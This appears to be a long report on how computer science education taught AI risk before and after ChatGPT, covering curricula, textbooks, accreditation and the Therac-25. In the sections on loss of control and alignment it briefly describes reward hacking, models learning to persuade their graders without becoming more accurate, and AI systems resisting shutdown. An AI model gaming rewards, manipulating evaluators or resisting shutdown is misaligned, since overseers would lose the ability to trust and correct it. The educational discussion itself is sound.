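# How computer science education taught the risks of AI before and after large language models

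## What counts as AI risk, and who decides what computer science students learn about it?

AI risk is a loose term for the harm that artificial intelligence does or might do, from a biased loan decision to human extinction. Computer science students may learn about it in an ethics course, a single session of a technical course, a chapter of an AI textbook or, more recently, a whole course on AI safety. What they learn varies widely because universities choose what to teach and experts disagree about what the subject includes.

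The disagreement shows even within one series of expert reviews. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks such as upheaval in the labour market. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2026 edition leaves out to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. A student who used the 2026 edition as a guide to the whole field would find no chapter on bias.

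Researchers often divide the field in two. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses "AI ethics" for research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions, and "AI safety" for research on preventing misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. The division is useful, but the two categories overlap, since both camps claim the work on making systems reliable. Courses don't always follow it either. Stanford's CS 120, a course on AI safety, covers fairness as well as alignment and future risks.

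### Four kinds of harm

Most of what students hear about AI risk falls under bias, jobs, security or loss of control.

Bias means that a system treats some groups of people worse than others, often because it learned from records of past unfairness. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes a session on bias in Harvard's introductory machine learning course. A philosopher presented the case of an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business reason but produced results that correlated with applicants' race. Whether this was discrimination can depend on the theory used, since one theory holds that the wrong lies in sorting people by race and another that it lies in keeping a disadvantaged group down. The class then discussed COMPAS, a tool that courts use to predict whether an offender will reoffend, and a mathematical proof that several reasonable definitions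 of fairness cannot, in general, all hold at once. For homework, the students designed a fair hiring algorithm and defended their choices.

*Repository Entry for CS 189* (Vredenburgh, 2023) describes a lesson on jobs from Harvard's robotics course in 2018 and 2019. Students watched a promotional video for Spyce, a Boston restaurant where robots help prepare the food. They listed the goods that the work gave its staff, picked one, and proposed one technological and one non-technological way to improve it. The lesson addressed the quality of work, not whether AI will leave large numbers of people without it. Economists disagree on that second question. Bengio and colleagues report that some expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others expect employment and wages to fall significantly.

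Security covers attacks that people carry out with AI and attacks on AI systems themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill equally useful to attackers and defenders. In class, AI risks can be hard to separate from general security questions. Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) describes a session in a systems security course where students asked whether a company may plant a bug in its own data that would destroy a hacker's machine, a question that would arise even without AI. Stanford's CS 120 addresses AI more directly with its material on adversarial vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that let an attacker craft an input to make a model fail.

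Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people cannot correct. Definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, requires only that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Courses tend to teach the topic as an engineering problem. Slides from Stanford's general AI course, CS221, cover reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing what its designers wanted. One remedy is to forbid certain actions, but the system may then exploit whatever the designers forgot to forbid. Another is to have people judge the system's outputs,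 train a second model on their judgments, and use that model to steer the first.

### Alignment and catastrophic risk

The slides present this last method as an approach to "the alignment problem". Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it goes wrong. First, designers may give the system a goal that only approximates the one they have in mind. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people who graded them, but their answers were correct no more often than before. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal from its training even when the designers specify the right one. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

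Stanford Embedded Ethics' *Reinforcement Learning* describes an ethics component that asks students to compare several targets for a chatbot: what the user intends, what the user prefers, what is in the user's best interests, and what is morally right. These can easily conflict, for instance when a user wants help with something self-destructive.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, whether from misuse, accident or loss of control. It is a separate topic from alignment, and conflating the two probably causes much of the confusion about what students learn. The agent that walked past its coin was misaligned but hurt no one. An AI system that helped a terrorist make a biological weapon would be doing what its user intended, and it could cause a catastrophe. A lecture on alignment is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the class discussed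 catastrophic risk. Some courses do teach the two together. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes an undergraduate course that covers bias and fairness in week ten and "AI Alignment and Existential Threats" in week thirteen.

### Who decides what students learn

No single body decides what a computer science degree covers, but professional societies have the most general influence. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) issued its first curriculum guidelines in 1968, the computer society of the engineering body IEEE joined in 1991, and in 2020 the two invited the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) to help with the edition now known as CS2023. Eaton and Epstein, who represented AAAI on that project, explain in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* that the guidelines divide topics into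 a core for every student, a deeper core for those who study an area in earnest, and electives. An hour of class time on the first group is called a core hour, and core hours are scarce because small colleges must be able to fit them all in. Volunteers write the guidelines, and universities around the world draw on them but don't have to follow them.

Accreditors have more leverage because they can withhold approval from a degree program. ABET, an American accreditor, reviews programs against published criteria. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) requires that graduates can make judgments based on legal and ethical principles, and that the curriculum cover security, privacy, and the effects of computing on individuals and society. Universities choose which courses cover these topics. The criteria specific to computer science degrees do not mention AI, so a department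 could meet ABET's ethics requirements without discussing AI.

Attempts to change this have moved slowly. In February 2025 the board of CSAB, the society that leads on ABET's computing criteria, voted not to advance a proposal that would have required substantial coverage of AI in computer science degrees. In July 2026 ABET's computing commission proposed adding the responsible use of AI to the required topics in every accredited computing program. According to CSAB (2026), final action on that proposal will come in fall 2027, almost five years after ChatGPT's release. "Responsible use" is also broad, and a department might take it to mean a lesson on how to work with a coding assistant. The criteria for degrees in AI are further along. The draft lists "Ethics and responsible AI" among the fundamentals, and CSAB gave 6 November 2026 as the date of the final vote and fall 2027 as the criteria's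 start.

Below the accreditors, textbook authors supply the readings, and departments decide which courses to offer and which to require. Departments have little room to add courses. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), a study from Northeastern University, describes a circular problem. Most programs don't require a full ethics course, so they don't hire people qualified to teach one, and then they have nobody to teach it if they later decide to require it.

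The individual instructor comes last in this chain and may matter most. Deek's *Syllabus for IS 350 Computers, Society and Ethics*, for a course at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, shows several of these influences. The course goals meet some of ABET's requirements. The textbook is the 2025 edition of Michael Quinn's *Ethics for the Information Age*, though Deek also accepts the 2020 edition. Several instructors teach the course in parallel with shared content, and Deek has added 14 segments on AI to his own section. The topics he lists include algorithmic fairness, robots and work, and deepfakes, but not loss of control. A student in another section may learn much less about AI for the same credit.

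Where the material is taught in the degree matters as much as who chose it. A standalone course spends a whole term on ethics or safety, while embedded teaching adds a short lesson to a technical course. In the Harvard program that Grosz and colleagues founded, a philosopher and the computer science instructor pick an ethical problem connected to the week's material, build one or two class sessions around it, and set an assignment. The founders had noticed in their own elective courses that even students who cared about ethics forgot about it when absorbed in a technical design, and they hoped that repetition across many courses would make considering it a habit.

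Whether ethics is taught in its own course or within other courses is a separate matter from whether students must take it. A module in a compulsory programming class reaches every student who attends, while even a very good elective on AI safety reaches those who were already interested. Counts of how many programs require ethics therefore depend heavily on which kinds of teaching researchers include. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) compares two such counts. One study found that 33% of 250 programs required a standalone ethics course. Another, which also counted embedded teaching, found that 55% of 100 American programs required ethics. The samples differ too, so the gap may not be due only to embedded teaching.

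### Why November 2022 is the dividing line

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Students and their professors gained access to a general-purpose AI system at the same time. Matthew Kopec, who directs Harvard's embedded program, told the Harvard Gazette that its founders once had to work hard to persuade computer science faculty to give up class time, but that after ChatGPT, faculty requests exceeded what the program could supply. Kopec has an interest in saying so, but the change also affected CS2023. Eaton and Epstein recall that large language models came into wide use in the 18 months between its first draft and final version, and that the committee had to work them in.

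The line is still blurry. Dougherty traces the modern movement to put ethics into computing courses to the mid-2010s, when algorithms already in use had failed publicly. The proof about conflicting definitions of fairness dates from 2016, and Harvard's pilot began in spring 2017. By fall 2021, a year before ChatGPT, some undergraduates were also learning about alignment. Wells (2023), in *CS 182 Repository Entry*, describes an ethics session in Harvard's general AI course that term and notes that the students had already had lectures on fairness and value alignment.

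Courses also lag behind events. A 2023 syllabus may be the 2019 version with only the date changed, and guidelines that appeared after ChatGPT's release were mostly written by a committee that started before it. Teaching about bias was already increasing, so its rise between 2021 and 2024 might have happened without chatbots. ChatGPT's release date is a more informative dividing line for topics that ordinary courses barely covered before it, and for changes that instructors themselves attribute to ChatGPT.

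### What the evidence can show

Guidelines are evidence of what a committee thought students should learn. Accreditation criteria show the minimum a department must do to stay accredited, and a textbook shows what an instructor could have assigned, though many instructors skip the last chapters. Syllabi are closer to what was taught, but they record only plans. Vredenburgh's plan for the robotics session has seven steps and allows the instructor to stop after the fourth, which would omit the whole discussion of what employers owe their workers. Searching syllabi for keywords can also mislead. Deek mentions ChatGPT in a passage about plagiarism, which a careless count would include as teaching about AI.

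Records of teaching can be incomplete, too. Dougherty went through the modules in the Harvard program's public repository from 2017 to 2023 and found none in the theory of computation. Yet in The Harvard Crimson (2023), a student, Swati Goel, recalled skipping a module in Computer Science 121, "Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science", because the assignment didn't count toward the grade. Perhaps the program never posted the module, or Dougherty filed it under another subfield.

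Most surveys of students don't measure what they retained. Grosz and colleagues surveyed students briefly after each session of their pilot, and in every course more than 80% of respondents agreed that the session had been interesting. That is encouraging for the teachers, but it doesn't show whether the same students could spot a biased dataset at work two years later, under a deadline. The Northeastern researchers, who also relied on surveys, called their study "merely an early step" and proposed pairing such surveys with established tests of moral reasoning.

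## What did computer ethics courses teach before machine learning spread?

Until about 2012, students who learned about the dangers of computers in class mostly did so under the name "computer ethics". Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had raised such worries around 1950, before these courses existed. He wrote about automatic factories that would put people out of work, and he argued against machines that make decisions in war games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* treats Wiener as the founder of the field. But few scholars followed his lead at the time, and the philosopher who named the subject in the 1970s didn't know of Wiener's work on it.

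### The first arguments and the first courses

The best-known early warning about AI came from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could treat patients. This appalled Weizenbaum, who explained why in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that a computer may reach a decision by calculating, but the work of a judge or a therapist takes wisdom and an understanding of other people that comes from living a human life. In his view, people should not hand that work to a machine, however well the machine seems to do it.

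John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, answered Weizenbaum in a hostile review that a computer therapist would be moral if it cured people. They disagreed about whether a good result is enough or whether a patient or a defendant is owed the judgment of another human being, a question that better technology can't settle. Weizenbaum also worried that people kept relying on programs that had grown so large that nobody understood them any more. Teachers came to regard him as one of the field's early authors, and Weckert's anthology *Computer Ethics* reprints two of his essays, from 1969 and 1972, in its history section.

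The teaching materials came from philosophy. In 1976 Walter Maner was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia when he noticed that computers often made the cases harder and sometimes seemed to create entirely new problems. He proposed a field called computer ethics and designed an experimental course, mainly for computer science students. In 1978 he put together a "starter kit" for other teachers, with sample course descriptions, objectives and teaching tips. It covered privacy, computer crime, "computer decisions", dependence on technology and professional codes of ethics. Maner handed it out at workshops, and a publisher issued it in 1980. In *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, Bynum recalls attending one of those workshops in 1978 and developing his own course the next year.

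Deborah Johnson, a colleague of Maner's, thought computers raised old moral problems in new forms and doubted that they created new ones. For example, a huge database threatens privacy, but privacy was already a moral concern. Maner replied that some computer cases have no good analogy outside computing, so people can't apply their existing moral intuitions to them. In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996), he used this to argue that computer ethics was an academic field in its own right, and he also warned against letting it become moral indoctrination.

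Johnson's side of the debate reached more students because her textbook, *Computer Ethics* (1985), soon became the main text for computer ethics courses in English-speaking countries. It covered the ownership of software, privacy, the responsibilities of computer professionals, and the fair distribution of technology and power. Later editions added hacking, technology for people with disabilities, and the internet.

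### Moor's policy vacuums

The field's most influential theory also dates from 1985. In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor observes that a computer can do anything people can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps in between. He calls this "logical malleability" and argues that because of it, computers will spread into almost every activity and change many of them. People will then be able to do new things, and often no rule will cover the case or the existing rules won't fit. Moor calls such a gap a "policy vacuum" and sees the main task of computer ethics as working out what should fill it.

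This is harder than applying an ethical theory to a new case, because the concepts are often unclear as well. For example, a government that wants to protect computer programs from copying first has to decide whether a program is more like the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally protects, or a process, which patents protect. Some wrongs that involve computers don't raise such questions because they are ordinary crimes, such as stealing a computer from an office.

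Moor admitted that his argument relied on a forecast about how far computers would spread, so he added a second argument that did not. Most of what a computer does is invisible to its users. This can hide deliberate abuse, as when a programmer sent the fractions of a cent left over from bank interest calculations to his own account. It can also hide value judgments. SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, sometimes suggested an American flight when a better one was available. Finally, some calculations are too long for any human to check. Moor's gravest example was the military's use of computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The computer might be wrong, and there might be no time to confirm its assessment, but deciding without it might be more dangerous.

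A teacher who assigned Moor's essay in 1985 could have raised much of what later courses would call AI risk. SABRE was a biased system, although it favored one airline over its rivals rather than discriminating against a group of people. Moor also discusses teenage hackers who broke into a nuclear weapons laboratory, and asks what will happen to work when robots run the factories. The nuclear example comes closest to loss of control, but the danger there is that people will trust a calculation they can't inspect, and the essay never suggests that the machine might pursue its own goal.

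### The Therac-25

The standard case for teaching safety was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and government records.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
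|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer; would otherwise have needed a new hip |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably lower | Needed surgery; survived with minor disability |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Became paralysed; died of complications after five months |
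| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | 4,000–25,000, by different tests | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April; already had terminal cancer |

The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current, because a metal target and a filter stood between the beam and the patient. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the full-strength beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received an overdose.

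In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected the letter. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error it detected changes only at the start of that period. The operator was experienced and fast, so she made the correction within those eight seconds, but too late for the machine to detect it. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, and a dose far below the prescribed one. She was used to harmless error messages, so in the March accident she pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. The video monitor and the intercom to the treatment room weren't working that day.

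The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The program used a variable to record whether the machine still had to check the turntable's position, and any number except zero meant yes. The setup routine added one to the variable each time it ran. The variable could not exceed 255, so on every 256th run it rolled over to zero and the machine skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments.

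An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same editing error as the machine in Tyler but never hurt anyone, because separate hardware circuits blocked a dangerous beam. At a teaching center in Chicago, fuses kept blowing whenever a new class of students started practising on the Therac-20. A physicist there eventually traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment settings. AECL had left many of those hardware safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

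Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 textbook on system safety, lists the lessons, starting with overconfidence in software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet without justification it put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. The company also treated reliability as proof of safety because the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone. AECL did little software testing. A manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then conceded that this meant 2,700 hours of use. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, replaced the design, and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. The staff in Yakima believed this, which is partly why they didn't suspect the machine when their first patient developed burns.

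Leveson and Turner drew the broader conclusion that fixing bugs one at a time won't make a dangerous machine safe. There will always be another bug, so engineers have to design the whole system on the assumption that the software will sometimes fail. They added that taking a couple of programming courses doesn't qualify anyone to write software that lives depend on.

The Therac-25 case spread widely. UC Davis' *Ethics in an Age of Technology* (2008), the reading list for an ethics course, assigns Leveson and Turner's 1993 article under the heading "Our Profession". The US Naval Academy's *Ethics*, notes for a single class within a computing course, goes through AECL's safety analysis. The case is very good for teaching humility, but it isn't typical. Leveson and Turner pointed out that most computer-related accidents involve no coding error, because the software does what its specification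 requires and the specification has left something out. This is much closer to a failure of alignment, where the goal itself is wrong. A student who remembered the Therac-25 as a story about two bugs would have missed this more common kind of failure.

The courses also had little visible effect on practice. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) reported that engineers were still replacing hardware safeguards with software and trusting made-up probabilities, and she called for computer science practitioners to learn more about engineering for safety. Many of the engineers she had in mind were hardware engineers, who may never have taken a computer ethics course.

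### Where the textbooks put AI

Textbooks of this period did cover AI, usually inside a chapter about something else. Sara Baase's *A Gift of Fire*, one of the longest-lasting, has a chapter on errors, failures and risks. *Errors, Failures, and Risks*, Fodor's slides for an ethics course at Stony Brook University, follows that chapter from the Therac-25 to whether to trust the human or the computer system, and then to whether society depends too much on computers. In the fourth edition of her book, published in 2012, Baase also has a short section on intelligent machines, and in its title she asks whether they might mean "the end of the human race". So a widely used ethics textbook did mention extinction a decade before ChatGPT, but in one subsection of a chapter on how to evaluate technology in general.

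Michael Quinn's *Ethics for the Information Age* gave AI less prominence. Pearson's page for the eighth edition lists ten chapters, including ones on intellectual property, computer reliability, and "Work and Wealth". None has AI in its title, although this edition came out around 2020, well after machine learning had spread. Privacy had grown from one chapter in the third edition, published in 2008, to two in the eighth. Chapter titles are a crude measure, since Quinn discusses robots in the chapter on work, but they show what an instructor planning a term would have seen first.

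Other books covered the subject in other contexts. Edgar's *Morality and Machines* includes a passage called "Robot Errors and Robots as Threats" in a long catalogue of computer failures, between medical risks and nuclear energy. A course reader from Oxford University Press includes "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger humanity. The editors put it under "Historical and Cultural Contexts", next to a history of the personal computer. Students who read it there learned about catastrophic risk as a cultural debate, and probably did not see it as something they might have to prevent at work.

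### How ethics became a course of its own

Accreditation made ethics hard for computer science departments to leave out. The Computing Sciences Accreditation Board (now CSAB) began accrediting American computer science degrees in the 1980s and came to require some teaching on ethics. By the late 2000s, ABET's computing criteria covered much the same ethical and social topics as today's, but they were loose. A department could satisfy them with a term on privacy and software piracy, and some departments sent their students to a philosophy class. Goldweber and colleagues found in 2011 that only about 5% of schools didn't cover social, ethical or professional issues at all, but coverage at the other schools ranged from a full course to a lecture or two.

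In the early years teachers had few models to copy. *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)* records a collection of just eleven course outlines from 1990, two of them specifically on ethics for computer professionals. Some early teaching came at the start of the degree. In Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* (2020), a philosophy professor recalls using, in a 1986 introductory computer science course, an ethics anthology that Johnson had co-edited.

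Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist, wanted computer ethics to focus on the decisions professionals make while building systems. In 1991 he presented a paper on computer ethics as a "capstone" course, taken near the end of a degree. The timing suits that aim because students about to start work know enough to follow a case like the Therac-25. A single course is also easy to show to an accreditor and needs only one willing teacher. But by the time students take it, they have spent three years learning to build software without it.

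ImpactCS, a project that the US National Science Foundation funded from 1994, tried to change this. The 1991 curriculum guidelines had called for teaching on social and ethical issues but had not given them a subject area of their own. The project's report *Consequences of Computing* describes how 25 philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists met in August 1994 to define what students should learn. They proposed adding a tenth subject area to the guidelines' nine technical ones. *Implementing the Tenth Strand* then divided it into five units, with lecture topics and laboratory exercises, and a third report offered models for spreading the material across the whole degree.

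Huff and Martin (1995) made the project's case on practical grounds in *Computing Consequences*, arguing that computer scientists in industry regularly face questions without precise mathematical answers. Their first example was who is accountable when bugs in medical software kill patients. But Martin, Huff and colleagues (1996) reported in *A Framework for Implementing and Teaching the Social and Ethical Impact* that most computer science faculty lacked the expertise to teach the material and weren't aware of the need for it. Two decades later, Harvard's embedded program got around the lack of expertise by bringing in philosophers.

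## What have the international curriculum guidelines required?

ImpactCS wanted the curriculum guidelines to treat social and ethical issues as a subject of their own. By 2013 they did, but their AI section mentioned ethics only once, on a line marked elective. Ten years later, CS2023 made bias, fairness, privacy and human oversight of AI part of the core that every student should learn. Its AI topics, including the optional ones, do not cover alignment or catastrophic risk.

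### The editions up to 2013

*Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), the final report of the CS2023 project, summarizes the history of the guidelines. ACM's first edition, in 1968, classified the subjects and courses that made up the field, and the 1978 edition sorted them into core and elective. ImpactCS tried to extend the 1991 edition. In 2001 the guidelines narrowed to computer science, because related disciplines such as software engineering now had their own guidelines. An interim revision followed in 2008.

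The core grew from 280 class hours in 2001 to 290 in 2008 and 308 in 2013. At about 40 hours per course, 308 hours is nearly eight courses, which is a lot for a small college. CS2013 therefore split its core into a first tier of 165 hours, which departments were to cover in full, and a second tier of 143 hours, of which they were to cover at least 80%.

AI was entirely in the second tier. ACM's *Intelligent Systems (IS)*, the AI section of CS2013, has four hours on search, three on representing knowledge, two on machine learning and one on fundamental issues. A department could leave out a fifth of the second tier, or almost 29 hours, so it could skip all ten hours of AI and still meet the rule.

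The two hours on machine learning covered classification, overfitting and how to measure a classifier's accuracy, but not whether its mistakes fell more heavily on some people than on others. "Philosophical and ethical issues" was an elective item under fundamental issues, with no learning outcome attached. Most of the public failures that later brought AI ethics into the classroom had not happened yet. The separate area on social issues and professional practice had 16 core hours, 11 of them in the first tier, so students were supposed to learn some ethics, but none of it had to be about AI.

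### The arithmetic of CS2023

In CS2023, Kumar and colleagues replaced the two tiers with a common core for every student and an optional, deeper core. They cut the common core to 270 hours, the first reduction since at least 2001. AI still gained hours, while operating systems, for example, fell from 15 hours across the two old tiers to eight.

| Area | CS2013, first tier | CS2013, second tier | CS2023, core for everyone | CS2023, deeper core |
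|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Security | 3 | 6 | 6 | 35 |
| Society, ethics and the profession | 11 | 5 | 18 | 14 |
| All areas | 165 | 143 | 270 | Depends on the department |

The 12 hours of AI make up 4.4% of the core. Eaton and Epstein prefer to count 16 hours, or 5.9%, because the AI topics also include three hours of search that the guidelines list under algorithms and one hour of probability listed under mathematics. Both figures are correct, so any comparison of AI's share with another area's depends on which one is used.

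Three of the hours go to a unit called "Applications and Societal Impact". That is 1.1% of the core, and risk gets only part of that time. The class has to work through at least one real application, including how to clean the data, and get an overview of image generators and large language models, with their uses and pitfalls. The third task is an overview of AI's impact on society, which has six headings. If an instructor divided the three hours evenly among the three tasks, each heading would get ten minutes.

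Risk does come up elsewhere in the AI core. The introductory unit includes an overview of AI's economic, societal and ethical impact, and ethics is the last of nine topics in the four hours on machine learning. For comparison, search algorithms get five of the 16 hours.

The 18 hours for society, ethics and the profession are a larger block, but they have to cover eleven units, including intellectual property, communication skills and the history of computing. None of the units has AI in its title. Instructors could use AI examples in most of them, and many probably do, but a department could also cover the area using only examples from software piracy and data leaks.

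Kumar and colleagues wanted ethics taught throughout the degree, so they added a unit on it to most of the technical areas. These units usually have no core hours of their own, and departments decide how to spread the 18 hours across their courses. The AI section's unit on societal impact is an exception, with three core hours.

The section also advises teachers to spend that time discussing ethics, fairness and trust alongside the methods that raise these questions, "rather than covering ethics in a separate, dedicated class session". Its example is a class that uses decision trees, a simple machine learning method, to allocate land and then assesses the social and environmental effects of doing so. Harvard's embedded program works on the same principle. However, three hours scattered over a term are harder to check than a dedicated session, and they are easy to lose when the class falls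 behind.

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) recommended that curricula at all levels devote a significant part to ethical issues, and that these issues be taught throughout computer science instead of in standalone courses. It listed safety and control among them.

### Which risks are core and which are optional

CS2023 covers bias in more detail than any other AI risk. Its core distinguishes bias in the data set, in the algorithm and in the evaluation, and includes all three in both the machine learning unit and the unit on societal impact. For example, a face recognition system might learn from too few photographs of dark-skinned women, or its designers might tune it for overall accuracy at the expense of small groups. They might also test it on photographs with the same gaps as the training set and miss the problem.

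The six headings under societal impact are ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy and the use of training data, human autonomy and oversight, and sustainability. Regulation and legal requirements are listed on the same line as human oversight. The machine learning unit adds "unintended consequences" without specifying them.

The AI section covers intellectual property and the impact of AI on security only in the deeper core. Some of the gravest topics are optional. The elective unit on robotics includes autonomous weapons, liability for what robots do, their implications for people's work, and "human oversight and control". Another elective unit, on agents, covers the ethics of AI systems that interact with people and the rules for such systems.

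Jobs also get little attention. The introductory overview in the core includes the single word "economic" in its list of impacts, which can cover jobs, but an instructor could just as well use it to teach productivity or chipmakers' stock prices.

None of the topics in the AI section of CS2023 mentions alignment, AI safety, or existential or catastrophic risk. The report does use the phrase "loss of control", but to warn universities that they may lose control of their data if they move their courses to the cloud. The optional machine learning topics include inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their actions. Alignment researchers have studied this as a way for machines to learn what people want, but CS2023 lists it among other learning methods without connecting it to alignment.

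CS2023 allows teachers to cover loss of control but doesn't require it. Teachers may be able to cover a subject even if the guidelines don't name it, and "human autonomy and oversight" could easily include a lecture on AI systems that resist being shut down. But a lecture on whether a bank clerk can overrule a credit score would satisfy the guidelines just as well.

The security area, which might have filled this gap, has seven units on subjects such as secure coding, cryptography and digital forensics, but none has AI in its title. The report also has a chapter on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Kumar and colleagues describe it as a speculative exercise about how such tools might affect each area of the curriculum, and they ask readers not to treat the results as predictions. Where they discuss generative AI among the challenges facing computer science education,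 their concerns are course content, teaching methods, and exams that no longer work because students can get the answers from a chatbot. These are serious problems for teachers, but they have little to do with what students should learn about the dangers of the technology.

### The drafts before and after ChatGPT

The committee for the AI section formed in June 2021 and published drafts along the way, so readers can see what changed when ChatGPT arrived. ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Area* (2022) is a draft from 27 February 2022, and a second draft under that title dates from 20 July, four months before ChatGPT's release. The first draft after the release, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, came out in March 2023, and ACM revised it in August. Kumar and colleagues finished the report in January 2024.

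| Version | Core hours on applications and societal impact | New on risk |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 2, in the second tier | Data set bias, ethics, fairness, trust and explainability |
| July 2022 | 1 | Algorithmic bias and evaluation bias; economic and societal impact in the introductory unit |
| March 2023 | 2 | Pitfalls of image generators and language models; ethics of machine learning moves into the core |
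| August 2023 | 2 | Privacy and training data, human autonomy and oversight, sustainability |
| January 2024 | 3 | Regulation and law, unintended consequences; as options, autonomous weapons and human control of robots |

The CS2023 committee had included bias, fairness and explainability before ChatGPT was released. It had also advised teaching ethics alongside technical material, gently in February 2022 and more firmly in July. ChatGPT therefore probably had little effect on this part of CS2023.

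The March 2023 draft shows the clearest effect of large language models. It names ChatGPT, says that the public can now generate essays and fake photographs of real people, and adds a learning outcome on how generative models fail. One of its ten sample tasks for graduates is to automate basic customer service with a large language model while understanding what might go wrong. Another is to find and correct the bias in a machine learning model already in use. None of the ten tasks involves a system that pursues the wrong goal.

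Yet the heading on societal impact in that draft has the same three entries as in July 2022: ethics, fairness, and trust or explainability. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the committee treated chatbots as an important new technology with flaws of its own, but had not yet concluded that they required a longer list of social risks.

That list doubled in August. ChatGPT is a plausible reason for the addition of training data, since people had begun to ask whose writing the models had learned from. Its link to the addition of sustainability is weaker, because climate and energy were already concerns across the curriculum and the committee was revising the section anyway in response to comments. Privacy had been in the deeper core since March, as part of the ethics of machine learning, so adding it to the common core was partly a promotion of existing material.

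The topics closest to loss of control were added last. Until August 2023, the robotics unit covered sensors, navigation and how people work with robots, and the closest it came to a social issue was "trust". The final version added autonomous weapons, liability and human control as optional topics. Someone who read only that version might assume they were part of the original plan.

Core hours for societal impact rose from one in July 2022 to three in January 2024, but the February draft had already given the topic two, in the tier that departments could partly skip. The unit also took on more material, and some of the added time goes to explaining what image generators and language models are.

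Few outsiders formally reviewed the AI section. Kumar and colleagues count two reviews of it, both of the March 2023 draft, although the project had invited ten people to review that version. The area on basic programming received ten reviews over the two rounds. The AI drafts were also public and open to comment from anyone, and in summer 2023 the task force asked educators whether every graduate needed each core topic. People who thought alignment belonged in the guidelines could have said so, but the published count leaves out informal comments, so it is unclear whether any did.

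### The committee's reasons

Eaton, who chaired the AI committee, and Epstein explain that the guidelines had to last ten years in a rapidly changing field. The guidelines also had to suit small colleges, so the committee kept the core to a minimum and urged larger departments to do more.

Eaton and Epstein suggest that departments make even 16 hours manageable by spreading the material over courses they already require. An algorithms course could teach search, a mathematics course could teach probability, and a final-year project could involve machine learning. This is sensible for a small department, but it leaves the societal topics without an obvious place, because a data structures instructor can explain search trees without covering human oversight.

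These reasons explain the short core well, but they don't explain why alignment is missing from the optional topics. The optional part of the machine learning unit has 19 headings, including recommender systems and the hardware that machine learning runs on, and adding another would not have increased the hours a small college was required to teach.

The ten-year horizon is not a full explanation either. The core lists Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Bard as examples "as of 2023", but Google had dropped the name Bard by February 2024, a month after the report was final. The problem of systems doing what their designers specified instead of what they meant is much older than any of these products and will probably outlast them.

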